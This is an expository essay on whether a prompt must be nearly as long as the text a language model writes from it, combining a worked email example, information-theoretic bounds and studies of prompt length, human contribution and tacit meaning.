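# How much a prompt must say for an AI to write what its author means

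## The argument about prompts and intended meaning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to written instructions. People use such models to draft emails, reports and essays under their own names. Their instructions are usually much shorter than the resulting text, so the model supplies part of the content. Writers and programmers disagree about how well models can do this. Some hold that instructions precise enough to prevent wrong guesses would be nearly as long as the finished text, so the author might as well write it. Others reply that a model with access to the author's files and past correspondence already has most of what a short instruction omits.

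An ordinary email shows the problem. Suppose Daniel has proposed merging his team's customer survey with the one his colleague Ruth runs. Ruth likes the idea but has to turn it down, because she has heard in confidence that the company will cut the survey budget. She types, "Write an email to Daniel declining his proposal to merge the surveys." A model given only this line might well write a polite, generic refusal.

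| What the line leaves open | What Ruth wants | What a stock refusal might contain |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | To give none, since the cut is confidential | "It doesn't fit our current priorities" |
| The relationship | The tone of two people who have shared an office for ten years | Formal thanks for a "thoughtful proposal" |
| What she may promise | Nothing | An offer to "revisit this next quarter" |
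| What must stay unsaid | Any hint that the idea was weak | Advice to develop the plan further |

The email would read well, but Daniel would wrongly conclude both that Ruth thinks little of his plan and that she will look at it again in three months.

Some short requests avoid this problem. Google's "Help me write" feature in Chrome accepts prompts of three words or more, and one of Google's examples is "Reply yes to this wedding invite with excitement". Almost any warm acceptance will do. A job advertisement is harder to get right from a short prompt. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a scientist who asks only for "a job description for a tech in a neurophysiology lab", and predicts that the result will be reasonable but probably not what the scientist needs.

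### How a model gets from a prompt to a text

"Prompt" here means what the author tells the model for this one text, in this case Ruth's single line. Her intended meaning is what she wants the finished email to say and do, including its emphasis, its purpose and what it must not imply.

In *Why AI can't take over creative writing*, the computer scientist David Poole explains how a model turns a prompt into text. The model predicts the probability of each possible next word from the prompt and the words generated so far. It then draws one, as if from a hat in which more likely words have more slips of paper, and repeats the process with the new word added. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different texts. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a huge body of existing text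 well. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions.

Unless the model stops to ask a question or leaves a marked blank, it will also write something where the reason for refusing Daniel belongs, whether or not Ruth supplied one. If she didn't, the model writes a default, meaning whatever it supplies on a point that neither the prompt nor any other records cover. Poole describes the result as roughly what a random person who had written the preceding text would write next, and concludes that output more detailed than the input must contain made-up details. In *Prompt Mass*, mosh0110 adds that all users share the same parameters, so the less a prompt contains, the more its author gets what everybody else would get. Defaults are often fine. *The Benefits of Lazy Prompting* (2025), a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a quick, imprecise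 prompt is sometimes the faster way to work.

Stored context means records that the model can use besides the prompt, such as past writing, earlier chats, notes and an organisation's documents. Aylmer Anderson's *Most AI prompting problems are context problems* lists the common forms: workspaces that keep files and instructions for reuse, memory that stores a user's preferences, and connections to email, documents and customer records. Software copies passages from these into the model's input, or the model runs a search and receives the results. An old email in the input affects the next word through the same computation as Ruth's own line, but Ruth has to write only the prompt.

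How much a prompt must say also depends on how particular its author is. Hillel Wayne, a writer on software, makes this point about programs in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. If somebody asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres, thousands of programs fit the request, including phone apps and command-line scripts, but only some would satisfy that person. Adding "a textbox on a website" rules out many of them but leaves open whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. Wayne considers a specification sufficient once the person would be satisfied with any good-faith program that fits it, however many details remain open.

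For prose, the acceptable set is all the texts the author would accept as saying what they meant. A prompt is underspecified if it fits several texts and the author would accept only some of them. One good draft does not show that a prompt was sufficient, because another draft from the same prompt might fall outside the set.

Authors differ greatly in how wide their sets are. The programmer Simon Willison lets models write documentation but edits out sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because they state a rationale that the model invented (Willison, 2026). At the other end, *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak and Claude, 2026), an essay by a blogger and the model he writes with, says openly that the human keeps some of the model's arguments and examples because they are interesting, even where he would not have written them himself.

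### The argument in premises

The argument that a safe prompt is nearly as long as its text can be set out like this:

  1. A model has only its training, the prompt and whatever stored context it can reach.

  2. On any point where the prompt and the stored context are silent, the model supplies a default.

  3. Some defaults fall outside the acceptable set.

  4. To prevent a wrong default, the author has to put words about that point into the prompt.

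  5. A text of any substance has many such points, and the author cannot tell beforehand which defaults will be wrong, so the prompt has to cover nearly all of them.

Conclusion: A prompt that is safe against wrong guesses approaches the length of the text, and the author might as well write the text.

People who make the argument rarely state premise 5, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If only a few defaults go wrong and the author can tell which ones, a few extra sentences in the prompt are enough to correct them.

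The argument often combines three claims of very different strength. The first, which is close to a truism, is that a model cannot use information it does not have. If nothing in the training, the prompt or the records bears on whether Ruth may promise a second look, even a very skilled model cannot work out the answer, though it may guess right.

The further claim that some wrong guesses are therefore unavoidable depends on which responses are acceptable. The model that answers the wedding invitation lacks many facts about the couple, but none of them affects whether its reply is acceptable.

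The claim that preventing wrong guesses takes as much work as writing the text could be false even if wrong guesses are common. Ruth could add: "Give no reason, promise nothing, and make clear that I liked the idea." Those thirteen words deal with three of the four rows in the table. Whether a similarly short addition would be enough for a long, personal essay depends on how many points the author cares about and how many words each one takes, which is partly a question for information theory.

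### "Just publish the prompt"

In writing about prose, the argument appears mostly as a complaint from readers. Panickssery quotes two versions in *Just Posting Some Prompts*. Jacob Falkovich grants that models "write fine enough" if the author tells them exactly what to say, to whom and how, including the whole structure of the argument and the author's personal connection to it. But Falkovich argues that such an author has already said it all, though only to Claude, and should "just publish the prompt". Byrne Hobart also wants the prompt, but in order to have ChatGPT write the essay "in the context of my interests".

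Falkovich and Hobart make different arguments. Falkovich has in mind a long prompt, so complete that the generated text is redundant. Hobart's request makes most sense if the prompt is short, because the reader's own stored context then fills in what the author's might have. Clayton Ramsey, a computer scientist, is closer to Hobart. His essay *I'd rather read the prompt*, as quoted in Hidde's *The human input is more interesting*, concludes that the output "has less substance than the prompt" and lacks human vision. On this view, the model adds padding. One can consistently believe both that the prompts people actually write are too thin to be worth expanding and that adequate ones would be too long to be worth the trouble, but only the second position, Falkovich's, is the argument set out above.

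A commenter on *Don’t let LLMs write for you*, a post by the editor Justis Mills, reaches Falkovich's conclusion from practice and then limits it. For blog essays and book chapters, the commenter writes, Claude cannot grasp the ideas better than their author can "unless I first clearly express them myself". For technical specifications the same person lets Claude choose all the words, because only the decisions matter. In the terms used here, the acceptable set for an essay is narrow and the one for a specification is wide. (Some people would add that writing is how they find out what they think, which is a separate reason to do it oneself.)

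Cantrill (2026), in *The revolt of the reader*, also tells authors to "just give us your prompt" or, better, to use it as a skeleton and write the piece themselves. Cantrill objects to generated text mainly on grounds of trust, arguing that readers should not have to labour over a sentence the writer did not work to create. This objection would apply even if the text matched the author's meaning in every detail, so it neither supports nor weakens the claim about length.

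Panickssery had seen many such demands but nobody posting prompts, and so posted eleven, with links to the reports that Claude produced. Only some are the original prompts. The others are "research specs" that Claude wrote from prompts Panickssery could no longer recover. The spec for a report on merging the cities around San Francisco Bay is under eighty words long. It sets the thesis, names four cities to absorb and lists the topics to cover, but leaves the evidence, the comparisons and the weight of each argument to the model. A commenter on *Posting some prompts*, the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, thought that prompts work well only if they ask the model to go and do research, which leaves it room to decide, or give the exact argument "in tedious detail". The commenter worried that anything in between, a thesis with no argument, produces an automated advocate for whatever the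 author typed.

### The older argument in programming

Programmers had this dispute decades before large language models. Dijkstra (1979), one of the founders of computer science, wrote *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* against the hope that people might one day instruct machines in ordinary language and so leave more of the work to the machine. He argued that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across an interface is also work, and a badly chosen interface can add work on both sides. He also thought formal notation a privilege, because its few simple rules exclude nonsense that ordinary language lets through. What people call the naturalness of their native language is, in his view, the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He blamed the stagnation of Greek mathematics on its continued reliance on words and pictures.

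This argument is about precision, and its point about length comes from a saying among programmers that a specification complete enough to generate a program is already code. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) reproduces the comic strip that made the saying familiar, and its author, a software engineer for decades, largely agreed with the saying until about late 2025.

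Gabriella Gonzalez still agrees in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all. OpenAI says an agent can build Symphony, its project for coordinating coding agents, from a specification document. Gonzalez found that much of this document was effectively code, including database fields listed in prose, a formula for the delay between retries, and whole algorithms in pseudocode. When Gonzalez gave it to Claude Code and asked for a Haskell version, the resulting program had several bugs. Even after fixes, it made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository. The specification was already a sixth the size of the program, and Gonzalez expects that enlarging it to remove the failures would end like the map in Borges's story, which grew as big as the empire it depicted.

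That was one attempt, with the tools of March 2026, and a bug can come from poor coding as easily as from a gap in the instructions. The size comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. In a discussion thread on *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, one reader counted 3,388 lines of text documents in the project against 16,063 lines of program, and took the difference as evidence that specification and code are different things. Brooker (2025) objects more fundamentally that sceptics imagine going from a vague request to a perfect program in a single step. In practice, the developer and model work in repeated rounds, and the context builds up as they go.

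Gaps in a prompt are harder to detect when the output is prose than when it is code. Wyman, in *The Next Turn of the Spiral*, accepts that a specification simpler than its program cannot determine it uniquely, and observes that in traditional programming the missing part shows up as an error message or a failed test. A language model fills in the missing part without warning, using whatever its training makes likely. A programmer can still run tests on the resulting code, but no such test will catch the offer to "revisit this next quarter", so Ruth has to notice it herself.

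### The counterargument from stored context

The reply accepts premises 1 and 2 and disputes how much the author has to type. It depends on a distinction between standing information, meaning facts and preferences that hold across many of an author's texts, such as style, audience and history, and occasion-specific information, which is what the author wants to say in this text and has not recorded before. In the same form as before:

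  1. A model can use stored context as well as the prompt.

  2. Much of what a one-line prompt leaves out is standing information.

  3. The author's or the organisation's records already contain most of that information, and the software can find the relevant passages when the author asks for a text.

  4. Where the records settle a point, the model follows them instead of a default, and the author types nothing.

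  5. What remains is occasion-specific information, which is usually short compared with the text.

A short prompt with good stored context can therefore keep the output inside the acceptable set, and the prompt need not be nearly as long as the text.

Companies that sell writing tools make this case most loudly. Superhuman's *Context beats prompts* attributes generic output to models that began every session "from zero", so that users had to explain the brand and the campaign again each time. That diagnosis does not depend on Superhuman's commercial interest. For individual authors, Gwern (2025) proposes in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* that a model be trained to interview people, choosing the questions whose answers would most help it understand them and personalise its output. The author would then create the records once, on purpose, and use them for many texts.

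The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 5. Poole doubts premise 3 for creative writers, since models do not typically have a large body of one author's work to learn from. Poole adds that the author will want to produce something different anyway, which bears on premise 5. Aylmer Anderson warns that connected records can help but can also add noise.

Ruth's email shows where the reply is strong and where it is open to challenge. Ten years of messages to Daniel would give the model the right tone, and if his proposal is on file, the model could mention what was good in it. A finance memo might even contain the real reason for refusing. But a model that finds the memo can also leak it, unless the records or the prompt mark the cut as confidential. And if Ruth decided only this morning to promise Daniel nothing, the records won't contain that decision until she types it.

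## How long a prompt must be in theory

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can measure how much an author has to type to convey a decision like Ruth's. Its unit is the bit, the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. If Ruth is as likely to offer a second look as not, her choice takes one bit to convey. A choice among eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish eight options.

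Most choices are lopsided, so the general measure is surprisal:

surprisal of an outcome = −log₂ (probability of the outcome)

An outcome with a probability of 80% has a surprisal of 0.3 bits, and one with a probability of 5% has 4.3 bits. In an efficient code, an author therefore needs only a very short message to ask for the usual thing and a longer one to ask for something odd. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) in a text, and the tokens' surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole text.

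### What "only what it is given" means

Information theory turns the first premise of the argument for long prompts, that a model has only what it is given, into an inequality. Let M be the author's intended meaning, X the prompt, C the stored context and Y the finished text. The model is fixed, so its parameters are the same whoever is asking, and the random draws by which it picks words have no connection with the author. Mutual information, written I(M; Y), is the average number of bits by which seeing Y lowers the surprisal of M. The data-processing inequality is then:

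I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X, C)

The output cannot carry more information about what the author meant than the prompt and the stored context carry together. A reader who has the prompt, the stored context and the model learns nothing more about the author's meaning from the output, because the model made it from those three things plus unrelated random numbers. Somebody who sees only the output cannot know more than that reader does. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same rule for individual strings of data: running a program on a string cannot increase the information it shares with another string by more than a small logarithmic term.

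Longer reasoning or a more capable model does not loosen the bound, because two authors who write the same prompt and have the same records get drafts from the same distribution, even if they mean different things. The right-hand side equals I(M; C) + I(M; X | C), so the prompt has to supply only what the records leave out, and good records can make it shorter.

The inequality limits what the text conveys, but a model can be right about things nobody told it. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who turn down a colleague's proposal want to thank the colleague. A model that always adds thanks satisfies those 95, even though its thanks carry zero bits about what any author wants, since it would add them regardless. Only the other five have to type anything about thanks.

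How long a prompt must be depends on how much of the author's meaning differs from what the model would have written anyway, so the inequality alone does not show that prompts must be long.

### When only one text will do

The strictest author accepts only one text, word for word. If that text has 400 words, or about 530 tokens, and each token carries 3 bits, it holds about 1,600 bits.

The assumption of 3 bits per token is on the low side of the published measurements. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used the model Llama-3.3-70B to measure an average surprisal of about 3.7 bits per token across 925 human-written stories from Reddit. At that rate the text would hold nearly 2,000 bits. Shannon estimated about 1 bit per character from a game in which people guessed the next letter. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large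 language models and the entropy of English*, report 4 to 5 characters per token, so by Shannon's estimate the text would hold between 2,100 and 2,650 bits. They also found that the rate varies with genre, and that poems have more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia. In web text, the number of bits for each further character was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context. An office email is probably more predictable than Reddit fiction, so 3 bits per token seems a fair guess for it.

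The exact rate hardly affects the length of the prompt. A prompt in ordinary prose carries information at a similar rate to the text, here about 4 bits per word, so conveying 1,600 bits takes about 400 words. If the true rate is higher, the text holds more bits, but so does each word of the prompt, and the prompt still needs about 400 words. Falkovich is right in this author's case, and the prompt might as well be the text. The prompt never has to be much longer than the text, because the author can paste the text in and ask the model to repeat it.

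Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, shows in what sense surprisal is the length of a message. A single binary number can represent all of a model's random draws. Anybody who could set the first digits of that number could force the model to produce a chosen text, and the number of digits needed exceeds the text's surprisal in bits by less than two. About 1,600 binary digits would therefore fix the email exactly. One of the models in Scheibner and colleagues' study has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so each token could in principle carry up to 16.6 bits, and fewer than 100 tokens could hold all 1,600 digits. But those tokens would look like gibberish. No author could write them by hand, and a model set up for English prompts could not decode them.

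Some short prompts produce long texts exactly. "Write out the Gettysburg Address" is five words, and a model that has memorised the speech will return more than 250. Pass points out that a single well-chosen token can be worth hundreds of bits towards specifying a long output. This works because the text, or a strong association with it, is already in the model's parameters. It cannot work for every text, since there are far fewer short prompts than long texts. Hu gives the standard counting result that at most one binary string in 1,024 has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself.

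Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of counting in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* to prove that if prompts are limited to a fixed fraction of the answer's length, then for every model there is some sufficiently long answer that no such prompt can make probable. The theorem covers every possible sequence of tokens, including gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,278, there are about 2 to the power 8,800 sequences of 530 tokens, but only around 2 to the power 1,600 of them are plausible English at 3 bits per token. The unreachable answers could all be gibberish, so the theorem does not show that any particular email needs a long prompt.

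Yu and colleagues also have a result that is closer to practice. If prompts grow more slowly than answers, a prompt's effect on the average surprisal per token fades as the answers get longer, because a short prompt has less and less influence on the later parts. They advise keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the fading sets in, which depends on the model and might be 400 words or 400,000. Their advice also doesn't specify the right proportion, which could be 90% or 2%.

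### When any acceptable draft will do

Few authors insist on one exact text. Let A be the acceptable set and P(A) the probability that a draft written from defaults alone falls inside it. The information needed to get from the defaults to an acceptable draft is:

bits needed ≈ −log₂ P(A)

When A contains a single text, this is the surprisal of that text, which was 1,600 bits. If the author would accept one in 1,000 default drafts, it is about 10 bits.

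To see why 10 bits are enough, imagine that the author and the model share a numbered list of drafts written from defaults. The author finds the first acceptable draft and sends its number, which will typically be around 1,000 and take about 10 binary digits to write. At 4 bits per word, 10 bits is two or three words of prose.

Prompt length has a matching lower limit. A message of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b cases, so the model can produce at most 2^b different drafts. If no single draft has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of suiting the author, the chance of success is at most 2^b/1,000. Each extra bit can at most double that chance, and certainty requires about ten bits.

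The required length therefore grows very slowly as the author gets fussier:

| Share of default drafts the author would accept | Bits needed | Words of prose at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 5 |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 10 |
| One exact 400-word text | 1,600 | 400 |

In principle, even a very particular author, who would reject all but one default draft in a trillion, needs only about ten words. But the last column assumes that every word cuts down the possibilities as efficiently as a number on a shared list, and sentences are less efficient. "Please keep it friendly", for example, uses words for politeness and overlaps with what the model would have done anyway.

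### Thirty choices

A more realistic calculation counts the points an author cares about and the words needed to state each one. Suppose a 400-word text involves 30 independent choices, such as whether to give a reason and whether to promise a second look, and the model's default has an 80% chance of being right on each. Suppose also that stating a choice takes ten words, as in "Don't suggest that we might look at this again later."

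With no instructions, the probability that all 30 defaults are right is 0.8 to the power 30, or about 0.12%, which is roughly one draft in 800. On average, six defaults are wrong. If the author knows which six will fail, six instructions are enough, or about 60 words. If the author has no idea which will fail, the only safe prompt states all 30 choices and takes 300 words. The text and the model are the same in both cases, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from what the author knows about the defaults.

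The uninformed author also can't leave many choices unstated without a high risk of a wrong draft. Stating 29 of the choices takes 290 words and leaves a 20% risk. Stating 27 takes 270 words and gives roughly even odds of a wholly right draft. Stating 20 takes 200 words, half the length of the text, and gives a wholly right draft only 11% of the time.

Better defaults change the picture, as these figures for the same 30 choices show:

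| Chance that each default is right | Uninstructed drafts that are wholly right | Average words if the author knows which defaults fail | Words for certainty if the author does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.12% | 60 | 300 |
| 95% | 21% | 15 | 300 |
| 99% | 74% | 3 | 300 |

The last column stays the same because being certain without knowledge always requires stating everything. But at 99% it becomes odd to insist on certainty, and most people would send the short prompt and skim the result.

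The weakest assumption here is that the choices are independent. In Ruth's case, the greeting, the sign-off, the thanks and the level of formality all follow from her having shared an office with Daniel for ten years. Suppose the 30 choices fall into six groups of five, and the defaults in each group are either all right or all wrong. An uninstructed draft then gets every choice right 26% of the time. If ten words settle a group, 60 words settle all 30 choices, even for an author who knows nothing about the defaults.

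Dependence between points can also work against the author, because an instruction that fixes one point can introduce an error in another that would have been fine. For example, telling the model to say that the idea was good may make it more likely to wrongly offer to return to the idea next quarter.

An author can learn a model's defaults by using it for months, or by asking for a draft and reading it. The calculation assumes the author gets only one prompt, which favors the argument for long prompts.

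### Short prompts that exist and short prompts that people can find

Cosma (2026), in *Prompting Complexity*, defines the quantity that the dispute is about. Take a model f with its randomness switched off, so that each prompt p gives one output f(p). The prompting complexity of a text t is:

Ψ(t) = the length of the shortest plausible prompt p for which f(p) = t

"Plausible" restricts the search to text that a person could read, which excludes strings of gibberish that happen to work. A softer version asks only that the output lie within a distance ε of t, for some chosen measure of distance. The behavioural version replaces the single text with a set B of outputs that meet a specification:

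Ψ(B) = the length of the shortest plausible prompt p for which f(p) is in B

If B is the set of texts the author would accept, Ψ(B) is the length of the shortest prompt that would produce one of them. It equals the lowest Ψ(t) of any text t in B, so adding texts to B can shorten the prompt but never lengthen it. An author who would accept any email that does the job may therefore need a much shorter prompt than one who wants a particular email.

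Cosma illustrates the idea with Alice and Bob, who use the same model to write their emails. Alice expands rough notes into a long email, and Bob replies in the same way. The useful information is in the notes, and the shared model supplies the rest. Alice could therefore have sent Bob the notes instead, which is close to the complaint of readers who would rather have the prompt.

The measure depends on the model. Cosma stresses that one model may produce a text from a short prompt while another needs a long one or can't produce it at all. For a model with a limited input, the measure can be computed by trying every prompt, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt within a given length limit will produce a required answer is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. So no known method is fast in all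 cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A short prompt may therefore exist that the author cannot find. The same is true on a small scale in the thirty-choice example, where a 60-word prompt that works exists in both cases, but only the author who knows the defaults can write it.

Automatic search can find shorter prompts that produce similar outputs, at least by a generous standard. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models write 60 open-ended prompts, averaging 128 words, on subjects from mathematics to relationships. They shortened the prompts using three methods and compared the outputs with those from the original prompts. The shortened prompts averaged between 4% and 25% of the original length, depending on the method and the model. The outputs' average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.90 on BERTScore, which compares texts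 by meaning.

This suggests that long prompts contain a lot of redundancy, but it is weak evidence about what authors mean. For one of the two models, cutting prompts to 22% and cutting them to 4% gave the same average similarity of 0.89. Either the extra words did nothing, or the measure is too coarse to detect their effect. Juston and colleagues warn that it may miss "pragmatic nuances". A refusal that offers to revisit the plan and one that doesn't could score as near-duplicates, although Daniel would act differently on each. The benchmark was also the model's own output from the long prompt, and no author had said whether that output was acceptable.

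Theorists had already studied the trade-off between length and accuracy in a related problem, prompt compression, in which software shortens a long prompt before a model answers a question about it. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) applied rate-distortion theory, which Shannon also invented. The theory gives the shortest possible length of a description when the reconstruction may differ from the original by a given amount. For prompts, the rate R is the compressed length as a fraction of the original, and the distortion-rate function D*(R) is the smallest average error that any compressor can achieve at that rate. They measured error by the surprisal of the correct answer and by whether the model's most probable answer was wrong.

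Most existing compression methods fell far short of the limit on artificial prompts made of ones and zeros, for which it can be calculated exactly. Compressors that were given the question did much better, because they could drop everything irrelevant to it. Similarly, an author who knows which points the model would otherwise get wrong can leave out the rest.

### Information that does not help the model

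The calculations so far assume that the model makes full use of what the prompt contains. Pass's measure of a prompt's value tests this for a particular model and a particular output z. For a model that answers straight away, the value of a prompt p is:

value = log₂ [ P(z given p) / P(z) ]

Here P(z) is the probability of the output without the prompt. A value of b bits means the prompt makes the output 2 to the power b times as likely. For example, a prompt that raises the chance of an acceptable draft from one in 1,000 to one in two is worth about 9 bits. The formula does not include the prompt's length, so a long prompt can be worth much less than a few words, or even nothing. The value is negative if the prompt makes the output less likely.

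Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which complicates matters, because a model without the prompt might reach the same output by thinking for longer. Pass therefore adds a charge for thinking. For each run, the cost of producing z is the smallest value, over all the points t at which the reasoning could stop, of:

surprisal of z after t tokens of thinking + log₂ (cost of t tokens of thinking)

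The prompt's value in bits is the median base-2 logarithm of the computation needed to reproduce the output without the prompt, minus the same median with it. Without a prompt worth b bits, the output would typically take 2 to the power b times as much computation to reproduce. Pass also applies when many outputs are acceptable, provided that a program can check them. A program can check a mathematical proof, but only Ruth can judge whether her email is acceptable.

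Pass tried the measure on 12 school-level word problems, with 64 runs of each problem under each of two conditions. In one, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters saw only the problem. In the other, it also got the first step of the correct solution, placed at the start of its own reasoning. One problem says that a lake has 300 birds on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer than that on the third, and asks for the three-day total. The first step given to the model was the calculation that there are 600 birds on the second day.

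The hints were all correct, but they clearly helped on only six of the 12 problems. On the others, they did harm, made little difference or had mixed effects. In five of the six problems where the hint helped, it made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once. It helped when the model could think first, because the right answer then became probable after less thinking. In some cases a large advantage remained even when Pass penalized thinking much less, which suggests that the hint also steered the model towards the right answer. In a preliminary comparison, the same step had much less effect when it came in the user's message.

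The test shows that true, relevant information can be in the input without improving the output. The bit counts are therefore minimums, and a real model may need more information, or the same information put differently. The test used only twelve problems and one small model, so it cannot show how often hints fail in general, and Pass offers it only as an illustration.

### How much of the text comes from the author

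Critics of generated prose often have a different quantity in mind, namely how much of the finished text the human supplied. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, define it as a ratio. For a human input x and an output y:

φ = I(x; y) / I(y), where I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y given x)

I(y) is the surprisal of the output without the input, and I(y given x) is its surprisal with it. The numerator equals Pass's value for a model that does not think first. Dividing by I(y) gives the share of the output's surprisal that the input removes, so φ is near 1 if the input makes the output almost certain and near 0 if it makes little difference.

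To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of scientific paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. Models polished the full text or wrote a new version from a summary, from the title alone or, except for poems, from a subject of two to four words. For news, the article was about 530 words long, the summary 78, the title nine and the subject four. In all four domains, the measured human share fell as the input got shorter. It also fell when Xie and colleagues asked for longer texts from the same titles, since the same input was spread over more output.

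They also asked three annotators to compare 1,500 pairs of examples and say which had the larger human contribution. The measure agreed with the majority in 95.93% of pairs. That figure somewhat overstates how well the measure matches human judgment, because the pairs included only examples whose measured shares differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came where the gap was below 0.2. They also told the annotators to judge the information in the input relative to the information in the output, which is nearly the definition of φ. The result shows that the formula captures this notion well, but not whether it is the notion readers care about.

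In real conversations with ChatGPT, the human share was generally higher for requests to edit or rewrite than for requests for creative writing. In two examples that Xie and colleagues describe in detail, it was 92.86% for an editing request and 16.14% for a creative one. They also estimate the smallest share a human must have supplied when the prompt is unavailable. They assume that a plausible prompt would have lowered the surprisal per token to a level typical for the model, and attribute any excess to the human. These estimates agreed with the annotators in 92.87% of the pairs.

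A text can represent its author accurately even when the human share φ is low. In the loose case above, a prompt that only rules out the unacceptable drafts supplies 10 bits of a 1,600-bit text. The human share is then about 0.6%, yet every draft is acceptable, as with the excited reply to a wedding invitation. Conversely, if a model polished Ruth's own 400-word refusal and added one friendly line about next quarter, the share would be close to 1, but the email would still make a promise she did not want to make. So φ is relevant to the complaint that generated text pads a thin prompt, but it is very little use for judging whether a prompt was long enough.

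### Which version of the argument the mathematics supports

The claim that a safe prompt must be nearly as long as the text is true for authors who want particular wording throughout. It is nearly true for authors who have many independent requirements and can't tell which ones the model would meet unprompted, as with the 300-word prompt for a 400-word text. It is not true in general, because the length required depends on how narrow the range of acceptable texts is, how much the author's meaning differs from what the model would write by default, and whether the author knows those defaults.

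How narrow the acceptable set is doesn't determine how far it is from the model's defaults. A standard legal clause has a narrow acceptable set, since changing a word may change its effect, but the prompt can be one line if the model knows the clause by name. A wedding toast that mocks the groom is far from the usual warm default, but hundreds of versions would do, and a sentence is enough to ask for one. A personal essay with an unusual argument has a narrow acceptable set that is also far from the defaults, so the prompt may well be nearly as long as the essay. Ruth's email has a narrow acceptable set too, but she needs only thirteen words to correct most of what a stock refusal gets wrong, because she has seen enough of them to know what to expect.

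Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fifth premise, that a text has many points on which defaults might fail and that the author cannot tell which. No theorem shows whether this is true of ordinary writing. The figures of 30 choices, 80% and ten words are assumptions, and only measurements on real authors and current models can replace them.

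## Meaning the author has not put into words

The thirty-choice calculation assumes that the author has a definite meaning before writing the prompt and can state any part of it in about ten words. Both assumptions hold for most of Ruth's email. But some of what authors mean is hard to state at any length, and some of it doesn't exist yet when they write the prompt.

### Knowledge that authors cannot state

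The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who knows how to ride but can't tell anyone how he keeps his balance. He argues that people can describe what they attend to directly, but are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on while attending to something else. Examining those details directly doesn't solve the problem, because a detail examined on its own loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

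While Ruth writes, she focuses on the refusal and relies on ten years of watching Daniel take bad news. That experience might lead her to write "I can't make this work" where a stranger would write "this won't work", without noticing the choice. She can't include an instruction about that choice, however long the prompt is.

Tacit knowledge still shows in a person's writing, though. Ruth's old emails contain hundreds of such choices, so a model that imitates them might reproduce a habit she could never describe. She may also recognise a wrong sentence when she sees one. Both are reasons to prefer stored context and short prompts to long instructions.

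Writers disagree about how far an author can rely on recognition. Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. Schwitzgebel adds that once a text is on the page, a reader easily lets an approximate word pass. Grunewald, who has published research on AI chip smuggling, asked the model Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph introducing that subject and found eight faults in it. For example, the paragraph gave the compactness of chips as a reason they are easy to smuggle, but smugglers usually move whole servers, which are bulky, and label them as other goods. Hardly anybody would think to write "don't call the chips compact" in a prompt. Grunewald also doubts that someone who knew less about the subject would have spotted most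 of the faults afterwards.

The texts an author would accept after a quick read may differ from those they would accept after an hour's thought, which complicates the idea of an acceptable set. The moderators of the forum LessWrong made a rule requiring users to label text that a model wrote or substantially edited. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they warn that a model's edits often change the meaning in ways the author would not endorse and does not notice. One moderator wrote in the discussion below the post that people had been surprisingly bad at judging whether they really stood behind such text.

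A user in the same discussion dictated most of a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and did not notice it adding or dropping any points. The user later reread the same text, changed their mind about it, and found it "basically useless". They started rewriting everything by hand, mainly because the dictation had not been detailed enough to explain complicated ideas. This is one person's experience, and seeing a lot of bad posts may affect how the moderators judge the rest.

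### What the writer and reader already share

Much of what an email conveys is not in its words. In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to have some effect on the hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Grice later gave the example of a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance has been regular. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because the teacher would have mentioned anything better.

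A model asked to turn those two facts into a proper reference would probably add some warm sentences about the pupil's promise. Such sentences are normal in a reference, but together they would reverse the teacher's message. The teacher could prevent this with a short instruction such as "add nothing", but only after realising that the message depends on what the reference leaves out.

The silence conveys meaning because the teacher and the reader both know what such letters usually contain, and each knows that the other knows. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this common ground, or mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. They compare conversation to a piano duet, in which the players must agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo. People in conversation similarly update their common ground from moment to moment.

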